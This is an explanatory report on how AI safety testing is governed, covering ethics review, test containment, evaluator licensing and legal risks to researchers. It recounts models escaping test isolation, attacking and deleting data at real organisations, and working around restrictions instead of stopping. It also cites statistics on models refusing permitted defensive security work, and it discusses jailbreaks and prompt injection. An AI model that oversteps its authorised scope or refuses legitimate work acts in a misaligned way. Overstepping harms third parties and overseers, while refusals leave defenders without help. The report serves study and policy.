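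The researchers did not think they were studying people, so they did not consult the university's ethics board beforehand. When they asked later, the board agreed that this was not human research and gave them an exemption. IEEE S&P accepted their paper for its 2021 conference.

The maintainers disagreed, because the researchers had deceived them and used their time without consent. In April 2021, after another member of the same research group sent patches that looked useless or wrong, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned the whole university from contributing. Developers then rechecked 435 earlier contributions from the university and found that most were sound but 39 needed correcting. The researchers apologized and withdrew the paper, and IEEE S&P later added a research ethics committee.

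The board's decision looks wrong even by its own definition, because the researchers interacted with living people and recorded how they responded. Their mistake was probably to describe the target as a process for reviewing code, and the board and the conference seem to have accepted that description. If the researchers had listed everyone the experiment could affect, the maintainers would have been at the top.

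The researchers could have asked a few senior maintainers for permission and kept the others unaware, much as companies do when they test whether their staff fall for fake emails. This would have preserved most of the surprise, and someone with authority could have stopped the experiment. The same arrangement would suit a study of prompt injection against AI agents that sort bug reports for volunteer projects, since volunteers have to fix any problems the agents cause.

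### Tests that reached real systems

AI models can now cause harm during a test without deception by the researcher. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations.

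The Claude tests, built by an outside partner, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

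In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic examined the three cases again and added a fourth:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a name similar to its fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
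- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped when it realized that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly said they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that they were not, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the partner had isolated the tests as intended.

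Someone reviewing the plan could have noticed that the instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 test with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5, however, continued despite stronger hints that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clear instructions help, but a reviewer should also require a network that the model cannot leave.

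Watching a few trial runs would probably not have revealed the problem. The first three incidents involved six runs, which Anthropic found in a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 100 runs would have had a 0.4% chance of including an affected run. But all six came from one partner's exercises, and checking that partner's network connections before the tests would have taken far less work than reading thousands of transcripts afterwards.

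Isolating a model is harder when the test includes internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, during which the model took unauthorized actions. A check for accidental connections would have found nothing wrong, so a reviewer would have had to ask which sites the model could reach, who was watching it and how quickly they could stop it.

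In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported further unintended actions by Claude on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension removes the immediate danger, although tests on a copy of a website may not show how an agent would behave on the real one.

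Anthropic found that the safety filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. But testers commonly switch filters off to learn what a model could do for an attacker who had bypassed them, and requiring filters would often prevent them from learning this. Live monitoring interferes less with testing, and Anthropic's new monitors reliably blocked this behavior when it tried them on the incidents.

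An outside researcher can cause a smaller version of the same problem. If she hides instructions on a public web page to see whether her own AI agent obeys them, strangers' agents may read the page too. The intruder who attacked Cline had copied Adnan Khan's test material from a public repository before Khan published his findings. In a ten-minute review of the plan, a colleague might suggest using a private page or repository. A student who tests a chatbot through her own account has no comparable way to damage an outsider's computer, so reviewers checking containment would have almost nothing to examine.

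### What AI could borrow from biology

The United States has argued for more than a decade about *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The dangerous kind could make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread. In 2011, two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research. A federal advisory board recommended withholding key details but changed its mind after reviewing revised papers, and both were published in full in 2012.

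The case showed the weakness of waiting until publication to review research, since by then the altered viruses existed and many people knew how the teams had made them. The government then moved the review earlier. In 2014 it paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and from 2017 it required a special review before the health department funded work likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen.

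Under a policy issued in 2024, a researcher would check whether her project involved a listed pathogen or toxin and could have one of several dangerous results. A committee at her institution would confirm her assessment and help write a plan to reduce the risks, and the funding agency would have to approve the plan. Experiments that might create a pathogen with greater pandemic potential would also go to the agency's parent department.

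The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a stricter replacement. Researchers and institutions that broke the new rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

Parts of this system would suit AI. In some AI tests, as in some laboratory work, the experiment itself could escape. A reviewer can suggest a safer way to answer the same question, such as using a weakened strain in biology or a fictional company on a closed network in AI. The 2024 policy also covered only a limited set of biology experiments. An AI version could cover attempts to extract instructions for biological weapons, and tests that let a model attack computers without its usual filters.

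The comparison with research on dangerous pathogens does not hold for most jailbreaks. Pathogen research requires laboratories, trained staff and materials that a government can track, while anyone with a laptop can try to jailbreak a chatbot. Review tied to federal grants would cover universities but miss hobbyists and most work inside AI companies. Biologists can also start from a list of pathogens that changes slowly, whereas a list of forbidden prompts would be out of date within days and would be useful to attackers.

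Delay also affects the two fields differently. Nobody can protect people against a new virus within weeks, so delaying its creation can be purely beneficial. A jailbreak, however, usually exploits a weakness in a product people already use. If a committee takes three months to approve a study of it, the developer learns of the weakness three months later, and attackers can exploit it in the meantime.

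### Approving people

Most tests of released models happen under *open access*, where anyone with an ordinary account or a downloaded model can begin. Other arrangements depend more on who is testing.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the decision depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Nobody, beyond ordinary account checks | Nothing specific to research | Abusers get the same access |
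| Vetted access | Usually the developer | Identity, affiliation and purpose | The developer can turn away critics |
| AEF-1 standard | The evaluator, by adopting it | Access, independence, openness and disclosure | It assumes the evaluator can get access |
| Licensing | A government agency | Expertise, independence and methods | It may exclude small groups |

In a vetted program, the developer selects researchers and gives them something ordinary customers lack, such as free credits or a model without filters. The EU's Digital Services Act offers an alternative from a related field. Under the Act, a national regulator, rather than the platform, decides which researchers may study the internal data of large online platforms. The researchers must show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and the platform can object and propose other data.

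*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. An evaluator would record its questions, methods and required evidence before testing, and an oversight body would judge whether the requested access was proportionate. If the company still objected, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The plan requires approval of both the evaluator and the study, so it is thorough but probably too slow for someone who has just discovered a jailbreak.

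In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which outside evaluations take place. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founders include Transluce, RAND (a research organization) and METR (a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models), and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) says that an evaluator needs at least the freedom to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally access to the model's internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to repeat and vary its tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over its methods and how it presents its results. As the section on disclosure noted, it must also have a policy for reporting vulnerabilities.

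SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could help people create biological threats, has described how it meets the standard. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and reports which versions it received. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers can read a report before publication and identify confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavorable findings. SecureBio withholds dangerous biological details and states whether the omission affects its conclusions.

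These practices make it harder for a company to buy a good result. They help less in judging whether an evaluator can keep a model from escaping onto the internet, which was the problem in July. After those incidents, Anthropic set security requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and a fully independent evaluator could still fail to meet them.

Licensing goes further by letting a government decide who qualifies. Kalkar and colleagues describe several American versions. A California law passed in September 2026 lets organizations earn a state designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods, but does not require developers to hire them. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five approved organizations. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual audits by competent, financially independent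 auditors, although the law names no licensing body. The EU AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to help define the qualifications that outside evaluators of the most advanced models should have.

These state laws concern official audits. None of them makes it illegal for an unlicensed person to test a chatbot, so the student could carry on as before. But one federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, could harm her indirectly. It would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. If Congress passed it without a safe harbor for others, companies might come to see a license as the mark of a legitimate tester and be suspicious of anyone without one.

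### The dispute over Anthropic's bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that evaluators would need no license under the draft and would only have to register with the Commerce Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

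The main rival bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed through the same department. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker and argued that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Much of the anger concerned this threshold and the draft's power to override state laws, so it is not good evidence of what critics thought about licensing.

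Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had promoted for months into a bill, and did not include everything it wanted in a final law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answered that a company circulating a bill is showing what it wants Congress to pass. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the wording on state laws.

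There is a reasonable case for requiring evaluators to register rather than obtain a license. Few people are qualified to evaluate advanced models, and a slow or expensive licensing process could reduce their number. Licensing would also give the government a way to punish an evaluator whose findings it disliked. The case against registration is that a developer could look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers engage at least one "qualified independent evaluator," but registration alone does not establish that an evaluator is qualified or independent.

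A developer can undo the benefit of competent evaluators by consulting several privately and publishing only the most favorable report. If each of five evaluators independently had a 20% chance of missing a serious risk, the chance that at least one missed it would be 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Licensing evaluators would help only by lowering the 20%. Requiring the developer to disclose every evaluation it commissioned would remove the advantage of consulting five. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and pay evaluators from a common fund, instead of having each company pay its own.

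### Competence without exclusion

Testing evaluators' skill is fairer than judging them by their employer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest independent proficiency tests for evaluators, like the ones forensic laboratories use to check their staff. They also want evaluation teams to include people who know the places where an AI system will be used. Today's evaluators often share networks and views with the staff of the companies they examine, so even a technically excellent evaluator may overlook the same problems as the developer.

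Closer access to a company can make an evaluation more thorough, but it can also make the evaluator more dependent on the company. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies, and Anthropic is giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. METR is also investigating the incidents in Anthropic's security tests. Its agreement for that investigation covers transcripts and interviews with staff, who may share confidential information. The investigation will initially run for eight weeks. Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it needs, but both sides have to agree to any extension.

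Evaluators can protect their independence to some extent. FAR.AI caps revenue from commercial AI developers at 10% of its income (*We are committed to transparency*), and it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. A new group with one large client could not easily afford to do the same, so rules on independence may favor organizations that already have donors.

Groups outside a few rich countries face a further obstacle because they often depend on someone else's computers. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. African researchers who designed an evaluation but did not control the computing, funding and model access behind it had at most partial independence. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute created tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into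 Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and the published record does not show that Kenya ran any of the models.

The 12 projects are a small sample of publicly documented work, and the joint tests show who did what but not why. Still, a license that required evaluators to own a secure laboratory would probably exclude many of these researchers. They know things that staff at a laboratory in London may not, such as how a fraudulent message in Kiswahili should sound.

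Developers or governments could make it easier to contain tests while including more researchers by giving researchers remote access to a secure environment. A researcher would submit her plan, the host would check that the test could not reach the internet, and she would run it remotely on the host's computers. She would not need her own laboratory, and the host would not have to release an unfiltered model. The host could still cut her off after an embarrassing result, so she would need a written right to repeat the test and publish her findings.

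## What do restrictions cost research and public safety?

Restrictions have stopped some good-faith tests, limited the scope of others and kept some flaws from being reported to people who could have fixed them. Nobody knows how often this happens, because a test that never took place leaves no record. The best evidence comes from interviews with security researchers generally, not just those who study AI. The few documented cases that involve AI systems are mostly about closed accounts, not lawsuits.

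### Abandoned projects

For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain who had faced legal risk in their work, and eight professionals who support such researchers. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades. According to *Above the Parapets*, a summary by disclose.io, the team recorded 54 hours of interviews between November 2024 and January 2026.

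Some researchers have abandoned projects, withdrawn conference talks or avoided whole areas of research because of legal risks. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report that participants named contract law far more often than any other legal risk, because testing a system often means breaking its terms of service. After contract law, participants most often named the US anti-hacking law, followed by the US ban on breaking digital locks, defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Researchers can risk fraud claims when they open accounts under invented identities, for instance to see which advertisements a platform shows to different kinds of people.

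Reforming the anti-hacking laws would therefore not remove the most common worry. That worry also best fits the case of the student who made a chatbot recite novels, since she probably broke her contract but not the US anti-hacking law.

A legal threat can do damage even if it would fail in court. One participant who received threats over graduate school research was too frightened to eat and lost weight. A lawyer told the team that some companies back down as soon as a lawyer answers them, but this helps only researchers who have a lawyer. University lawyers were less dependable, and people who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt better protected in industry. Students and independent testers probably give up more easily than company researchers because they have less legal support.

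The study cannot show what share of researchers give up a project. In an open call for participants, *Research on legal risk experiences*, Park asked to hear from people who had at least had to think seriously about legal risks, so researchers who had never worried about the law had little reason to reply. The interviews also cover computer science broadly, from hardware flaws to studies of social media, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

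In *Under Pressure* (2026), a survey of security researchers and journalists, half of the respondents had received at least one legal threat, but most did not retract or change their work in response. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy nonprofit, had earlier interviewed twenty security researchers, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. Gizmodo's *New Study Makes Clear Just How Risky It Is* reported that some of them avoided any product with terms of service, while others thought the terms were unenforceable and tested the products anyway. Legal risk may therefore select for boldness, though companies would value other qualities more in the people who probe their systems.

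### Flaws kept secret

Some researchers keep testing but do not report the vulnerabilities they find because they fear legal consequences. Pisaniello and colleagues call this *stockpiling*. Vendors cannot repair vulnerabilities they do not know about, and the researchers become targets for hacking, bribery and coercion.

Three participants had received offers of "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and their silence, sometimes from people they could not identify. One said the money could have moved the whole family to a better neighborhood, and reported thinking about the offer but not selling.

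In the earlier worked example, silence about a repairable flaw led to 520 harmful uses, compared with 120 after private notice to the developer. The figure of 520 assumed that few attackers would learn of the flaw. If a researcher sells it to a criminal, abuse could rise as much as after publication, but without the public warning that might push the developer to act.

A stockpiled jailbreak for a hosted chatbot may soon stop working, because the developer can block it by chance in a routine update, whereas one for a downloaded model works for as long as people use that copy. It is unclear how many AI researchers stockpile jailbreaks. The closest evidence is from Longpre and colleagues, who found that researchers sometimes delayed disclosure, especially of their most sensitive findings.

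Fear of reporting a flaw is sometimes justified. *Research Threats*, disclose.io's archive of legal threats, describes four computer science students in Malta who told the company FreeHour about vulnerabilities in its timetable app. They gave it 90 days' notice, the same period Project Zero allows, and asked whether they might qualify for a reward. FreeHour later said that lawyers had advised it to go to the police, partly because of the deadline and the mention of payment. The police strip-searched three of the students and searched their homes.

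### Suspended accounts and smaller experiments

In August 2024, supporters of a copyright exemption for AI research cited *Masterkey*, a study of automated jailbreaking, as part of their evidence (Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4*, 2024). *Masterkey* kept one experiment small because of limits on requests and "account suspension risks upon repeated jailbreak attempts."

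If a researcher tries a jailbreak 20 times without success and then stops for fear of a ban, she can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 14%. A developer that cuts off testing early may therefore never learn whether its fix for a jailbreak worked.

The supporters also cited the 2024 open letter calling for a safe harbor. Its signatures show that many people were worried, but not how many had changed a project as a result.

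Worry can also steer researchers away from the most serious problems. Longpre and colleagues reported that a researcher might study mild text prompts instead of images or an AI system's use of tools, where the results could be more alarming. Many researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries something, so one suspension can discourage people who have never lost an account. Like the team's reports of suspensions, these observations are informal and include no figures.

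In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the proposal, Longpre (2024) said that less well-connected researchers also worried that testing a company's systems might hurt their chances of getting a job there. A safe harbor would not remove that fear, because a company does not have to explain why it rejected an applicant.

The most detailed individual case comes from *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, a statement written for the Copyright Office. In it, Boucher, an online safety researcher, describes finding that a major image generator would readily produce nude images that its own rules prohibited. He thought people could use the flaw to make fake nude images of real people. The company had no disclosure program, bug bounty or private contact for such reports, so he published his findings.

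Two weeks later a journalist reproduced the problem and wrote about it. The company immediately suspended Boucher's account, without an explanation or a chance to appeal. The company's terms may have given it grounds for the suspension, but it had removed a tester, and a second journalist then found that the flaw was still there.

Boucher did not open another account to check whether the flaw had been fixed, because he believed that doing so could make him liable for circumventing a digital lock. The Register of Copyrights later concluded that opening a new account after a ban is not circumvention. Legal uncertainty had therefore stopped a test that the anti-circumvention law probably allowed. Boucher also wrote that he would not have published at all if he had known of the risk.

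His case is close to the kind of example the Register wanted when she considered the exemption. But the company had already cut off his access, and an exemption would not have required it to restore his account.

### Has anyone gone to court over good-faith AI testing?

No lawsuit or prosecution over good-faith testing of an AI model appears to have become public. As of July 2026, disclose.io's archive listed 75 incidents in which security researchers had faced legal threats, and none of those since 2010 involved a test of an AI model.

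The archive depends on people coming forward, so it would miss a threatening letter that persuaded a researcher to stay quiet. AI developers can also close an account in minutes, so they need the courts less than a company whose software runs on customers' own machines.

In the nearest case, which did not involve research, xAI sued a man in 2026, accusing him of using Grok to make sexual images of children. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* called the suit probably the first by an AI lab against a user over how he used its product. According to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, xAI alleges that Grok refused his requests and that he kept altering them to get around its safeguards.

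Researchers who study jailbreaks also repeatedly alter requests that a model has refused. If a court ruled that doing this was enough to make a user responsible for the result, other developers could try the same argument against testers. A court could also decide the case on much narrower grounds, since the images would be illegal however the user obtained them.

In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from the company's test environment attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A public interest law nonprofit later sued OpenAI over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. An outside researcher who types prompts into a chatbot is very unlikely to do comparable damage.

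In conventional security research, a useful report can still lead to legal action. A German programmer who found a vulnerability in a company's software while working for a customer was later fined 3,000 euros for unauthorized access and spying on data. According to the archive, the police had confiscated all his work equipment, including five laptops.

### Refusals that block defenders

AI models can also hinder legitimate security work by refusing to help with it. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that such refusals put defenders at a disadvantage. This is a vendor's view, since Bianco writes for Cisco's threat research group, Talos, and Cisco sells security products.

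Bianco's main example is the attack on Hugging Face. The company's usual cloud-based AI model refused to help investigate, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which delayed its response. Bianco says Hugging Face could switch because hosting such models is its business, and that most companies could not. Bianco does not say how long the delay lasted or whether it made the damage worse.

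In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI data and testing company Scale AI analyzed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Everyone who wrote the prompts had permission to do the work, but the models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

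| Defensive task | Share of prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

These figures include outright refusals and vague answers that left out usable detail. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. The data contain no requests from real attackers, so they measure how much the safeguards hindered defenders but not how much abuse the safeguards prevented.

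Campbell and colleagues found that the models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload," compared with 11.2% of other prompts. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained such words. Those prompts account for roughly one refusal in eight, so alarming vocabulary cannot explain most of the refusals.

Telling the models about the permission made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students mentioned it, for instance by saying that they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. When the researchers removed these statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This test is better evidence than the comparison of vocabulary because the tasks stayed the same. The paper also reports a 50% refusal rate for prompts that both mentioned permission and used alarming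 words, but that figure seems to be based on only about ten prompts.

Some suspicion was reasonable, since attackers also claim to be researchers. Anyone can type that claim into a chat, and the model has no way to check it. A developer could check a tester's identity once and attach the result to her account, which would be harder to fake.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging each request by its content and ignoring claims about intent. It considers how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how dangerous the attack would be, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users need such help. A request for help securing a server should do well by these criteria, but a request for weapon instructions would do badly,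 even from a researcher who only wanted to see whether the model would refuse.

Refusals affect people who test AI models differently from people who defend networks. If the student's chatbot refuses to recite a novel, she can record the refusal as a result. But if she asks a second model to write test prompts or grade the answers, and it refuses because the material looks harmful, that refusal hinders her research. Campbell and colleagues did not study this kind of work, so their 12.2% figure does not estimate how often such refusals happen.

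### What outsiders have changed

Longpre and colleagues list many flaws that outsiders found in released models. For example, researchers bypassed safeguards by using languages with little training data, and removed a model's safety training through the developer's customization service. They argue that such discoveries help developers' teams. This is plausible, but a developer fixing a flaw is stronger evidence of a benefit than a published paper about it.

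Three cases from earlier sections led to product changes: the extraction of ChatGPT's training data, the model extraction study and Khan's article about Cline. The table gives estimates of what would have been lost if everyone had strictly obeyed each restraint.

| Restraint | ChatGPT's training data | Model extraction | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms or a law requiring the developer's permission | No test unless OpenAI agreed | Some of the work survives, because OpenAI approved the extraction from its models | Probably no test, because Cline did not answer messages |
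| Suspension for suspicious requests | The test might end before it showed the scale of the problem | The same, on services that had not agreed to it | Little effect, because anyone could file a bug report |
| A three-month advance review | A later repair | A later repair | A later repair, but perhaps safer handling of test material |
| A norm of silence until the developer has a fix | Perhaps no publication, because the deeper weakness remained | Little loss | Perhaps no repair |

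Requiring permission works best with developers that already pay attention to researchers. OpenAI answered the model extraction team, and the study went ahead. Cline ignored a finished report for 39 days, so it would probably also have ignored a request for permission to test. Companies that are unlikely to invite outside help often have the users who most need it.

Advance review might have helped Cline by keeping Khan's test material out of the public repository where the first intruder found it. A strict ban on testing might also have prevented that intrusion, but it would have left Cline with an agent that anyone could hijack.

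These estimates may exaggerate the losses, because the developers or other researchers might have found the same flaws later. The three cases came to light because the research went ahead, and developers rarely say what prompted a change, so nobody can use the cases to calculate how many repairs depend on outsiders. Boucher also found that publicity does not guarantee a repair.

### Do restrictions stop only the law-abiding?

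Critics of restrictions argue that criminals ignore them. One participant told Park and Thomas that terms of service would never stop real adversaries. Another pointed out that researchers publish their results and criminals do not, which makes researchers much easier to identify and threaten. Bianco similarly argues that an attacker can avoid refusals by choosing an open-weight model that does not refuse.

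The argument that restrictions hinder researchers more than offenders is strong against contract terms. A clause that forbids jailbreaking has almost no effect on someone who already plans to commit fraud, but a university lawyer may tell a student to obey it. The argument is weaker against filters and account bans, which affect people whether or not they respect the rules. Offenders can get around them, but doing so takes time and some skill.

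Many offenders have little of either. The best evidence that making abuse harder reduces it comes from Hughes and colleagues' study of criminal forums, where working jailbreaks became scarce. This evidence applies mainly to people who depend on methods they can copy.

Enforcement also catches some offenders. In its lawsuit, xAI says it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, leading to nearly 250 arrests in 2026. That is about one arrest for every 290 reports, although several reports may concern the same person. The company has an interest in looking vigilant, and the figures don't measure how many other people were deterred.

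A restriction can therefore prevent some abuse and still do more harm than good, if it also delays repairs. Suppose that a flaw leads to the same number of harmful uses each week until a researcher's report gets it repaired after *T* weeks. A new rule discourages a share *d* of the abuse but delays the repair by *D* weeks. The rule reduces total harm only if (1 − *d*)(*T* + *D*) is less than *T*, or in other words if

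*D* < *T* × *d* / (1 − *d*)

If the repair would normally take 10 weeks and the rule prevents 40% of the abuse, the rule is worth having if it delays the repair by less than about seven weeks. If it prevents only 10%, a delay of just over one week cancels the benefit. A contract term that offenders ignore prevents almost no abuse, so almost any delay makes it harmful. A filter that stops most casual offenders can be worth a longer delay.

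Nobody has measured *d* or *D* for a real restriction on AI research, but *d* will probably fall as downloadable models improve. Bianco wrote in August 2026 that these models had already closed most of the gap in reasoning. Hughes and colleagues found that criminals still considered them a poor substitute. Both may be right, because running the best open-weight models takes expensive hardware and some expertise, which a casual offender may lack.
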